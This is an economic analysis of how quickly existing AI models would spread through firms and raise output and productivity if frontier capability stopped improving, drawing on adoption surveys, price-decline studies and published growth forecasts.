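Airlines had to buy jets and ports had to build terminals, but anyone with a phone can use a new AI model on the day it comes out. This could make AI spread much faster than earlier technologies.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion". ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but they say the number had apparently only doubled a year later. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, less than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. Many doctors use AI, but often to transcribe their notes. About 12% used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

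They concede that instant access probably makes diffusion slightly faster. People adopting the internet in the 1990s had to wait until they could afford a computer, and many had practised at work or at a friend's house by then. People adopting AI don't have that wait, but they still need the practice. In a forecast, instant access mainly makes the adoption rate rise faster early on. It has much less effect on intensity of use, and it means that some of the easiest growth will already have happened by the time a plateau begins.

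Better software could also deepen use during a plateau. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, ChatGPT began choosing between quick and slow models automatically, and use of the slow ones rose sharply.

### Using AI to install AI

AI can help firms adopt it by connecting itself to their records, writing the training manual and answering staff questions, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it.

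How much time this saves depends on what causes the delay. If AI can speed up a share *p* of the work of reorganising by a factor of *s*, and the steps happen one after another, the time needed falls to

1 − *p* + *p*/*s*

of what it was. Suppose an insurer needs two years to bring AI into its claims department. It spends six months on software and eighteen on retraining staff, satisfying regulators and deciding who answers for mistakes. If AI makes the software work ten times faster, the project still takes almost 19 months. If software had been eighteen of the 24 months, the project would take less than eight.

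Software companies are a useful test because their products are mostly code. In September 2026, Narayanan wrote that AI now writes nearly all the code at many firms. They release new versions moderately faster, but they still need engineers, and it is unclear how much better off their customers are. Other delays are probably larger outside software. Much of the knowledge in a firm is not written down, so a model can't read it. American air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century because replacing it takes political agreement, even though its drawbacks are obvious.

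Newman points out that AI could spread even if slow firms never reorganise, because start-ups built around AI, or companies that ignore rules as Uber ignored taxi laws, could take their customers. Narayanan and Kapoor think that liability, regulation and customers' caution would limit this. Their argument is more convincing for hospitals than for advertising agencies or online shops. AI's help with its own installation therefore changes the forecast speed of adoption, most of all in markets that newcomers can enter freely.

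### Replacing people without reorganising

Some uses of AI don't require any reorganisation. A commenter on Crawford's essay had been asking artists to design decorative initial letters for a website, and expected the job to take months and cost thousands of dollars. When AI image generators became good enough, the commenter stopped asking that same night and made the letters with AI. Later the commenter made ten more for a Halloween theme that appears for a few hours a year, which would never have been worth an artist's fee.

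The commenter argues more broadly that a technology that helps workers spreads only as fast as they learn to use it, while one that replaces them can spread as soon as it is good enough. But this job was easy to replace, because the buyer wanted a finished picture, could judge it at a glance and had no colleagues who depended on it. Most jobs combine many tasks. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models but employs far more radiologists than it did when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, predicted the end of their profession. Narayanan expects AI to take over any task that people can specify clearly, leaving them the hard-to-define work in between.

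Given this objection, sudden losses will fall on people who sell finished pieces of work, such as freelance illustrators and translators, and many of those losses will come before a plateau or early in it. Employees whose tasks depend on one another are more likely to see their jobs change.

Some workers may even gain for a while. Crawford notes that railways at first increased the number of horses, which were needed to haul goods between the station and the farm. Horses lost their farm work only when the internal combustion engine made tractors practical, because steam engines were too heavy for the soil. If AI stopped improving, workers who now handle the steps between its tasks might keep their jobs for as long as the plateau lasted.

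But AI companies also choose whether to build products that replace workers or help them. Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* that too much AI research aims to replace workers and too little to help them. During a plateau, developers could still build either kind of product from the same models.

### Could AI research end the plateau?

Unlike jets, AI helps develop its own successors. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports that Claude led more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, by the company's own measure, up from under 1% in February. He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. AI already excels at well-defined mathematical problems, and he thinks AI research suits it even better because AI companies mainly want to know whether a change makes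 a model smarter or cheaper to train, which they can test, while mathematicians want to understand why a result is true.

METR's study of Anthropic is some of the best evidence on how much AI speeds up this work. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but the size of that acceleration is uncertain. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), progress is between 1.1 and 2.9 times as fast as before, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and 1.4 times as fast if METR includes other companies' models.

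Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, because a company whose researchers work faster will also buy more computation for their experiments. He uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computation for experiments)^0.45.

If AI multiplied research labour by ten while a shortage kept computation fixed, progress would be only about 3.5 times as fast. If a funding crisis halved computation, research labour would have to rise by about 76% to maintain the old pace. Using AI to do research could therefore make a plateau caused by a shortage of chips or money less severe, and might prevent a mild one.

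AI tools might help less with a shortage of ideas. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) thinks coding agents will make experiments far easier without making models "dramatically different in nature". In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, though he stresses that the data are poor.

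If progress stopped for technical reasons while AI was already leading a quarter of AI research, that would be evidence that this much help from AI was not enough to keep progress going. It might become enough later, as falling prices let companies run more AI systems as researchers. If progress stopped because of a legal ban on training larger models, those systems would help only if they found improvements the ban didn't cover.

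Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in 2025 that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, though they thought researchers were nowhere close to achieving this. By July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan was defending the framework "unless and until" self-improvement or something similar breaks with the past. He still expects obstacles outside the laboratory to slow AI's effects. For a forecast, AI research mainly changes how long the plateau lasts. An insurer still retraining its claims staff when the plateau ended would have better models to reorganise around.

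## How fast would today's AI spread?

An insurer that is retraining its claims staff has started to change how it works, but most firms have not. How many would follow during a plateau, and how soon, depends partly on why they are waiting. Economists have two main explanations for the delay.

### Copying other people

In the first account, adopters copy one another. A technology spreads slowly while few people have it, fastest when about half of its eventual users do, and slowly again once there are few left to persuade. The logistic curve describes this pattern:

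A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here A(t) is the adoption rate in year t, K is the ceiling (the share of people or firms that will ever adopt), r sets the speed, and t₀ is the year adoption reaches half the ceiling.

In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass added people who adopt without copying anyone, perhaps because they saw an advertisement. In his model, adoption grows at a yearly rate of

(a + b × A/K) × (K − A),

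where K − A is the share who will adopt but haven't yet, a is the rate at which they adopt unprompted, and b is the strength of copying. If a is zero, this is the logistic curve with r = b. With a = 0.03 and b = 0.4, adoption grows fastest after about six years. Raising a to 0.1 brings that forward to less than three. AI probably has a high a, because newspapers write about it constantly and anyone with a phone can try it.

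Neither curve helps much if the ceiling on adoption is unknown, and early figures are of little use in estimating it. Suppose 5% of firms use AI today and the growth rate r is 0.5 a year.

| Years from now | Adoption if the ceiling is 30% | Adoption if the ceiling is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 7.4% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 10.6% | 12.4% |
| 5 | 21% | 38% |
| 10 | 29% | 81% |

After a year, the curves with the low and high ceilings are about half a percentage point apart, because the ceiling barely affects growth while adoption is low. Adoption (A) grows at a proportional rate of r × (1 − A/K), where K is the ceiling. At 5% adoption, that rate is 0.42 with the low ceiling and 0.47 with the high one.

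Real forecasters also have to estimate r, which makes forecasting harder. Goldschlag, who writes for the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, reports that the share of US firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. A curve with a ceiling of 90% and an r of 0.5 passes through both points, and so does a curve with a ceiling of 30% and an r of 0.6.

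### Waiting until it pays

In the second account, firms know about the technology and wait until it is worth the money. A firm adopts when

N × (v − c) > F,

where N is the number of times a year it would use AI, v is what each use is worth to it, c is the price of each use, and F is the yearly cost of everything else, such as training staff and connecting the model to the firm's records. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, separate the same two costs. Outsiders can observe the cost of running a model fairly well, but the cost of fitting it into a firm's own systems is hard to measure.

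Suppose an AI check of an invoice saves $3 of staff time, and F is $20,000 a year. If each check costs $2, a wholesaler with 10,000 invoices a year would gain $10,000, which is less than F, so it would not adopt. If the price falls to 50 cents, the gain rises to $25,000 and the wholesaler adopts, even though the model is no better than before. Falling prices can therefore drive adoption throughout a plateau.

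Price cuts can't keep raising the ceiling indefinitely. A smaller wholesaler with 5,000 invoices would gain only $15,000 even if the checks were free, so it will adopt only if F falls. Once a use costs almost nothing, the ceiling depends on how useful the model is and how hard it is to install. K therefore changes whenever F or v does, so a forecaster can't read it off a curve as a constant.

Some recent adoption looks like firms and people crossing a threshold. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Copying at an r of 0.5 would have taken about four years to produce that increase. Models had probably become good enough to be worth a mathematician's time, though authors may also have become more willing to admit using them. If the best models stopped improving, jumps like this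 could come only from lower prices or better software around the model.

### How fast does the price of a fixed capability fall?

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), a report for Epoch AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) estimates that this is four times as fast as the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as the fall for lithium batteries. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok 2026) gives an example from GPQA, a graduate-level science test. In January 2025, scoring 75% cost about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, a small model did about as well for $0.0004 a question.

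Other estimates are lower. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given test score fell five- to tenfold a year from April 2024 to November 2025. They attribute about a threefold fall per year to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. The cost of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because newer models were bigger and reasoned for longer. That rise would probably stop in a plateau.

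Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, gives the most cautious figures. Zhu compared the list prices of text and code models with their capability and found that, at constant quality, the price per token (about three-quarters of a word) fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a plausible range of 10% to 59%. The central estimate shows no fall in 2026. Zhu could not establish any decline in the price per completed task, though that part of the data covers too few models to test Roodman's result.

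Roodman follows whichever model is cheapest at reaching a given score, while Zhu averages over all models on sale. Roodman's rate is therefore closer to what a firm gets if it keeps switching to the cheapest suitable model. But test scores can overstate how good cheap models are. Zhu found that six of the nine benchmarks that could be checked showed a pattern consistent with test questions leaking into training data, so a small model could match an older one's score without being as useful.

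The rates matter a great deal for tasks that are too expensive today. A job that needs $1,000 of computing today and is worth $100 to a firm becomes worth doing after about 11 months at Roodman's rate, 12 to 17 months at Gundlach and colleagues', and four and a half years at Zhu's.

In Zhu's data, companies cut the prices of models already on sale by only about 7% a year. Nearly all of the fall in prices came from new models, and small, cheap ones from OpenAI brought some of the largest drops in 2025. So if the best models stopped improving while small ones kept catching up, prices could keep falling. If companies released no new models at all, the $1,000 job might take more than thirty years to become worthwhile.

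Price no longer limits many ordinary uses. At $0.0004 a question, a dollar buys 2,500 answers, and a further price cut wouldn't lead more people to ask. Cheaper computing would mostly spread the use of AI for tasks that take a model hours. The spread of most other uses would depend on F.

### How long did earlier technologies take?

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster. For spinning machines, which date from 1779, the average lag was 130 years, according to the 2018 Marginal Revolution post *If technology has arrived everywhere, why has income diverged?*

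These lags run from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country. AI has already arrived almost everywhere with an internet connection, so 45 years is a poor guide to the rest of its spread. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), Comin and Martí Mestieri used data on 25 technologies and 139 countries to measure when technologies arrived separately from how intensively people then used them. Over two centuries, poor countries caught up with rich ones on arrival but fell further behind on intensity. AI could easily repeat this pattern, with chatbots on phones everywhere but heavy use in only a few rich economies.

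Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that gaps between countries in the use of a typical technology close by about 4% a year, which halves a gap in 17 years. The gaps closed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. They also found that technologies don't follow a logistic curve when the measure includes how heavily people use them. That makes sense, because a household with electricity counts as an adopter from its first light bulb but goes on buying appliances for decades. The curves in the tables above are therefore better suited to adoption rates than to how heavily adopters use a technology.

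The economist Paul David studied how American factories reached depth in their use of electricity. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in manufacturing, and they did not reach half until the 1920s. David's main explanation was that the old factories still worked, and their owners would have lost money by scrapping buildings full of shafts and belts early. Layouts with a motor for each machine spread as firms put up new buildings. In the threshold account, F included a whole factory. A logistic curve rising from 5% to 50% in twenty years, with a ceiling of 100%, has an r of only about 0.15.

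For AI, the equivalent of a serviceable factory is a firm's existing software, contracts and trained staff. Some of these are easier to replace than a building. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided not to buy some piece of software because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. Staff and legal responsibilities are harder to replace, because a firm can't change regulations or employment contracts by writing new software.

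### Who uses AI now?

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, concludes that AI adoption is growing rapidly among consumers and firms, but most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The paper relies mostly on analysis from June 2026.

The best official figures come from the US Census Bureau, which surveys a sample of about 1.2 million businesses. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 18% of firms were using AI in April 2026 and about 22% expected to be using it by the autumn. Firms' expectations have been fairly accurate, though recently a little high. At the start of 2025, about 9% planned to use AI within six months, and about that many were using it by the end of June, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). More than 20% later expected to use it in the first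 half of 2026, but the actual rate stayed between 17% and 20% until early May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

Adoption is uneven across industries. Between 50% and 60% of very large firms in finance, information and professional services use AI, while manufacturers, wholesalers and shops lag behind. Of the firms that use AI, 57% do so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Large organisations are moving faster on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). Tinkoff and colleagues found that 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier, while the figure at smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

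AI use seems to be spreading faster in Britain. Interviewers telephoned 3,503 businesses between January and April for the UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026). *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the share using AI doubled in a year, from 16% to 32%. That doesn't show that British firms are ahead of American ones, because the two governments ask different questions in different ways.

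Estimates of AI adoption can differ more between methods than between any two countries. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares surveys of American firms and individuals. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares survey answers with payment records from Ramp, a company that handles business spending.

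| Source | Who was counted | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonney and colleagues, April 2026 | US firms with employees, each counting once | AI in a business function, last two weeks | 18% |
| Allen, November 2025 | US individuals | Generative AI for work | 41% |
| Benaich, September 2026 | US businesses in Ramp's records | A payment for AI that month | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, winter 2025–26 | Firms of executives in four countries | Active use of AI | 69% |
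| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | Organisations of respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

Estimates of AI adoption differ largely because they count different businesses and weight them differently. The Census Bureau gives a three-person café the same weight as a bank. Weighting the same answers by number of employees raised the estimated adoption rate from 18% to 32% in the winter of 2025–26, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). Ramp's customers and McKinsey's respondents are probably more enthusiastic about technology than the average business, and only about 10% of firms answered the Census Bureau's survey.

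Survey wording also affects measured adoption. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether firms used AI in producing goods or services. It then began asking about use in any business function, and the reported rate rose from 10% in September to at least 17% in December. Some of that increase was real growth, but it was more than ten times the half-point difference after one year between a forecast that caps adoption at 30% and one that caps it at 90%.

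Managers may also not know that their staff use AI. Workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms reported using it in a business function. Firms that report using AI can also use it very little. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

### What keeps people from using it more?

McKinsey estimates that today's technologies could in theory automate more than half of working hours in the United States, Europe and Latin America. AI currently assists with 6.3% of American working hours, about an eighth of that share. The comparison is rough, because assisting with an hour of work differs from automating it, and McKinsey's estimate includes any automation that is technically possible, whether or not anyone would want it.

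Having to check AI's output is one obstacle to its spread. Gusev and Bernal Neira set off-the-shelf AI agents to work on theoretical research and within weeks had more results than they thought they could review in months. One of the models they used had been on sale for almost two months, so it could do this work before they noticed. They cite a survey of 637 scientists in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking its work. In the threshold account, checking lowers v, and cheaper computing doesn't change that.

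A plateau might help AI spread in one respect. A firm that uses the same model for three years can learn which mistakes the model makes and build checks around them, and an insurer can collect enough claims to price the risk. When a new model arrives every few months, the error rates measured on earlier models soon go out of date.

Liability slows adoption wherever someone must answer for mistakes. McKinsey reports that often no one in an organisation can say which actions an AI system may take or who is accountable when it fails. Only around 30% of the roughly 500 organisations it surveyed reached the third of four levels for AI governance, and about a third had no formal process for checking an AI system's security before using it. So far, poor security has not stopped many firms from adopting AI, but a serious attack could make regulators and customers much more cautious.

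Building skills and preparing data mostly takes time and money. Workers use AI for more tasks after having it for six months, and Soto and colleagues stress the cost of connecting a model to a firm's own systems. Many firms also haven't decided what they want from AI. Only 22% of the operations leaders McKinsey surveyed had a complete AI strategy.

Computing power is scarce for now. In October 2025 Microsoft had AI chips it couldn't switch on because it lacked data centres with electricity, and a new American power plant starts operating about five years after it requests a grid connection. But Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate that the world's chips could soon support nearly 2 billion agents if they ran on cheap models. Since AI companies spend most of their computing budgets on research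 and development, a plateau might also free some chips for customers.

### How many years would it take?

Use is already broad by one measure, since 62% of working-age Americans use generative AI, but firms are further behind. A reasonable threshold for broad use is half of American firms using AI in at least one business function, compared with 18% in April 2026. The threshold for deep use could be AI assisting with a quarter of all working hours.

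| | Quick case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Broad use: half of US firms | r = 0.9, ceiling 90%: about 2 years | r = 0.3, ceiling 60%: about 8 years |
| Deep use: a quarter of US working hours | r = 0.34, ceiling 50%: about 6 years | r = 0.15, ceiling 30%: about 20 years |

The quick case for broad use assumes that use spreads at the rate implied by Britain's doubling, and the slow case assumes a little over half the speed of the older Census series. The quick case for deep use assumes that assisted hours keep growing as fast as the time AI saves, then level off at about half of working hours, the share McKinsey thinks technology could automate. The time AI saves rose from 1.4% to 2.2% of working hours between late 2024 and the spring of 2026. The slow case assumes that deep use spreads at the speed the electric motor did. All four cases use logistic curves, which fit depth of use badly,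 so the figures for deep use are less reliable than those for broad use.

The speeds in the quick cases come from years when models were improving. A plateau could slow adoption, because better models attract new users. It could also speed adoption, because firms would have less reason to hold off for a much better system. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

Most of the uncertainty about broad use comes from the ceiling, the largest share of firms that will ever use AI. If the ceiling is below 50%, AI will never reach half of firms. The ceiling depends on small firms, because most American firms are small, and a café or a plumber may never have enough uses for AI to justify the trouble of setting it up. Price cuts won't change that, but simpler products might, for example if AI were built into the booking or accounting software a plumber already uses.

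How fast deep use spreads depends on whether reorganising a firm around AI takes about as long as replacing its software or as long as replacing its factories. Professional services might be nearer the first, and hospitals nearer the second. AI researchers also seem to expect long delays. In a survey that RAND reviews in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, their median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. Their median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires firms to deploy the machines, was 2116. The gap is 69 years, though full automation is a far more demanding standard than a quarter of working hours, and answers to such questions change with their wording.

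Every number in the table depends on how capable models are when they stop improving. If progress stopped a year later, with models that needed less checking, each use would be worth more and the ceiling would be higher. Poorer countries would take longer on either measure. About a quarter of the world's population is still offline, and with earlier technologies, differences in how intensively countries used them lasted longer than differences in when countries got them.

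## How much would output and employment change without better models?

Wider use of AI raises output only if it makes work cheaper. Most forecasts that hold capability fixed estimate the effect with one line of growth accounting, the method economists use to trace where growth comes from:

TFP gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital, the usual measure of technical progress. Making a task cheaper raises TFP in proportion to the task's share of total spending. Suppose a country spends $100 billion a year on production, $5 billion of it on paperwork. If AI makes paperwork 20% cheaper, the country can produce the same things for $99 billion, so TFP rises by about 1%. Even making paperwork free would raise TFP by only about 5%.

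The rule works best for small changes. If AI made half of all tasks almost free, the other half would take up nearly all spending and hold back further growth. The rule also leaves out new products and new kinds of work, so it would not have counted most of what companies did with cheap shipping.

### From GPT-4 to the models of 2026

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu applied the rule in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He started from ratings, by researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere, of how much of each task GPT-4 could do. He concluded that about 20% of the economy was *exposed*, meaning that AI could do most of the work in those tasks. He then assumed that firms would find AI worth using for 23% of the exposed tasks, so it would affect 20% × 23% = 4.6% of the economy within ten years. With an average cost saving of 14.4% on those tasks, the gain over the decade is

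4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%,

or less than 0.07% a year. US TFP already grows by about 1% a year, so nobody could pick out an effect of that size in the statistics.

The cost saving is smaller than the labour saving because wages are only part of what a task costs. If AI saves a quarter of the labour on a task, and labour makes up 60% of the cost, the task becomes 15% cheaper.

Acemoglu's figure for exposure may have been too low even for GPT-4. Arnon used the same ratings in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, a forecast for the University of Pennsylvania's Penn Wharton Budget Model research group, and found that 40% of the economy was exposed. The raters had sorted tasks into five groups and given the middle group a score of 0.5. Acemoglu took this to mean that AI could do exactly half of the work, and left the group out. Arnon included it because the raters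 defined it as tasks where AI could do between 50% and 90% of the work. Including this group accounts for most of the difference between the two estimates.

The 23% figure is also doubtful. It comes from Svanberg and colleagues' 2024 study of when computer-vision systems would be cheaper than workers. The price of using a language model has fallen several-fold since then, so firms should now find AI worth using for more of the tasks it can do. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel also started from the GPT-4 ratings and estimated a gain of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, at least seven times Acemoglu's.

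Models can also do far more than GPT-4 could. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) describes GDPval, an OpenAI test of assignments from 44 occupations that take professionals seven hours on average. Expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, as good as a professional's or better in 83% of cases. But each assignment is self-contained, and models newer than GPT-5.4 still fell short on the messier work of Epoch AI's own staff. So AI can now contribute to a large share of office tasks, but people still have to check much of its work.

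The table applies Acemoglu's 14.4% saving to larger shares of the economy. The 50% in the last three rows is close to McKinsey's estimate of the share of working hours that current technology could in theory automate.

| Inputs | Exposed share | Share of exposed tasks for which firms use AI | Tasks affected | TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 20% | 23% | 4.6% | 0.7% |
| Arnon's exposure | 40% | 23% | 9.2% | 1.3% |
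| McKinsey's exposure | 50% | 23% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| The same, with wider use | 50% | 50% | 25% | 3.6% |
| The same, with full use | 50% | 100% | 50% | 7.2% |

Most of the range comes from how much firms use AI for the tasks it can do, which can keep changing during a plateau.

Survey data suggest that Acemoglu's forecast for 2034 is already out of date. Americans already use AI in 6.3% of their working hours, more than the 4.6% of tasks he expected after ten years. They report saving about a quarter of their time on that work, which would make it 15% cheaper, close to his figure. Together, these figures imply a TFP gain of about 0.9%.

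Official statistics don't show a gain that large. Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI has had only a small effect on overall productivity so far, and that the recent pickup in US productivity growth probably reflects factors that predate generative AI. This could be consistent with the larger gain if workers keep much of the time they save for themselves. One economist surveyed by Karger and colleagues also pointed out that reorganising makes firms look less productive at first, because national accounts include the cost of retraining staff and redesigning processes but don't treat the result as an asset.

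The rule gives a rough forecast for a plateau. If AI assisted a quarter of all working hours and saved as much on each as it does today, TFP would be 25% × 15% = 3.75% higher than without AI, or about 2.8% higher than now. That 2.8% gain would add nearly 0.5 percentage points a year to TFP growth if deep use took six years to arrive, as in the quick case above, and 0.14 points if it took 20 years. The computing boom of the late 1990s added about 0.65 points a year, according to an estimate that Karger and colleagues cite.

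Output would rise by more than TFP in the long run, because more productive firms also buy more equipment. A standard approximation divides the TFP gain by labour's share of income, which gives an output gain of 2.8% / 0.6, or nearly 5%. These estimates assume that people use the time they save to produce more, and that late adopters gain as much per hour as early adopters.

### Why published forecasts differ

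A technology that stops improving makes an economy larger but doesn't make it grow faster forever. Arnon expects AI to add 0.01 points to US TFP growth in 2025, 0.18 points in 2030 and about 0.2 points at the peak in 2032. The boost then fades as firms run out of tasks worth handing to AI. Arnon projects that output will be 1.5% higher in 2035 than it would be without AI, nearly 3% higher in 2055 and 3.7% higher in 2075. A boost to growth of slightly less than 0.04 points a year remains, because the industries that use AI most also tend to grow fastest.

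But this is not a fixed-capability forecast. Arnon assumes that the labour saved on each task will rise from 25% to 40% over the coming decades, and that the affected share of the economy will rise from just under 10% to about 15%. If both stayed at their starting values and labour made up 60% of costs, the long-run gain would be

9.2% × 25% × 60% ≈ 1.4%,

so more than half of the 3.7% depends on those increases. In a frontier-only plateau, falling prices could still raise the share of tasks worth automating. If that share rose as Arnon expects but the saving on each task did not, the gain would be about 2.3%.

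In a 2025 study of conversations with Claude, Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory of Anthropic estimated that it let people finish a typical task about five times as fast. They calculated that if the whole economy adopted those models over ten years, without further improvement in the models, US labour productivity would grow 1.8 percentage points a year faster and end the decade almost 20% higher than it otherwise would.

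The estimated speed-up is probably much too large, because Claude estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, and the calculation left out the time people spend checking its work after the conversation ends. Anthropic's economists have since become more cautious. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which McCrory co-wrote, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) instead use field trials and data from leading firms, and assume that AI currently makes people between 35% and 57% more productive on the tasks they use it for.

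Korinek and colleagues model the US economy until 2030 in three scenarios. In the modest one, the gain per task never rises above 35%. AI affects 4% of all tasks by 2030, about the same share as in Acemoglu's forecast, and raises TFP by 0.7%, the same as in his. GDP rises by 1.6%, more than TFP, because firms also invest more. The capital stock is 2.3% larger and capital earns 40% of income, so the extra capital adds 0.9% to GDP. In the other two scenarios, AI spreads further and becomes more useful for each task.

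| Forecast | Capability | Adoption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 20% of tasks exposed, as rated for GPT-4 | 4.6% of tasks in ten years | TFP 0.66% higher after ten years |
| Arnon, 2025 | 40% of tasks exposed, labour savings rise from 25% to 40% | Spreads like earlier technologies such as the web | Output 1.5% higher by 2035, 3.7% by 2075 |
| Tamkin and McCrory, 2025 | Claude models of 2025, fixed | Whole economy within ten years | Labour productivity grows 1.8 points a year faster |
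| Korinek and colleagues, modest | Gain per task fixed at 35% | 4% of tasks by 2030 | GDP 1.6% higher by 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | Gain per task rises to 57% | 12% of tasks by 2030 | GDP 8.3% higher by 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | Productivity more than doubles on affected tasks | 30% of tasks by 2030 | GDP 32.4% higher by 2030 |

A plateau would rule out the extreme scenario. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language guide to the model, says that scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. The modest scenario is the closest to a plateau, but it still lets the share of tasks within AI's reach rise from 14% to 20%. Some of that rise could happen without better AI models, because the 14% measures the tasks for which people already use Claude, not everything it can do.

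The modest scenario may also understate how far existing models could spread. It assumes that people will use AI for only 20% of the work it could do by 2030, up from 10% in 2026. Some economists who reviewed the economic model told Anthropic that the scenario understates what the data already show. If AI use spread faster, a plateau could lead to results between the modest and substantial scenarios, though probably later than 2030.

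### What do economists expect if progress is slow?

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 *superforecasters* (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. They asked how likely three scenarios for AI in 2030 were. AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario, can collaborate on most kinds of work in the moderate one, and beats people at most mental and physical tasks in the rapid one.

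The table gives the economists' average probabilities and their median forecasts for the United States. The labour-force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| GDP growth a year, 2025–2030 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| GDP growth a year, 2045–2050 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
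| Labour-force participation, 2030 | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% |
| Labour-force participation, 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% |
| Working hours assisted by AI, 2030 | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% |

Most official and private forecasters already expect growth of about 2% a year until 2030, so the economists seem to think slow AI progress would add very little by then. The economists also expect labour force participation to fall in every scenario, largely because the population is ageing. Karger and colleagues treat the slow scenario as roughly what would happen without AI. On that basis, AI accounts for the other 4.2 percentage points of the fall in the rapid scenario by 2050, or about 10 million jobs.

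The slow scenario is a poor guide to what would happen if AI stopped improving now, because AI has already exceeded much of what the scenario describes for 2030. In that scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and it rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. The 27-hour time horizon that METR measured for today's public models and the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture both go well beyond that, although METR's tasks are tidier than freelance jobs.

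The moderate scenario assumes AI that can do more than today's models, such as run projects lasting several days while reliably managing suppliers and budgets. It also assumes robots that can load a dishwasher in any American home, though those depend little on better software. So if AI stopped improving in December 2026, its ability at office work would be between the levels in the slow and moderate scenarios.

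Adoption has also spread faster than the economists expected. If the share of working hours assisted by AI keeps growing as quickly as it has since 2024, it will pass the slow scenario's 8% in 2027, three years early.

The 2050 figures are less useful for forecasting a plateau. The scenarios specify capability only for 2030, so respondents could imagine models improving a great deal afterwards.

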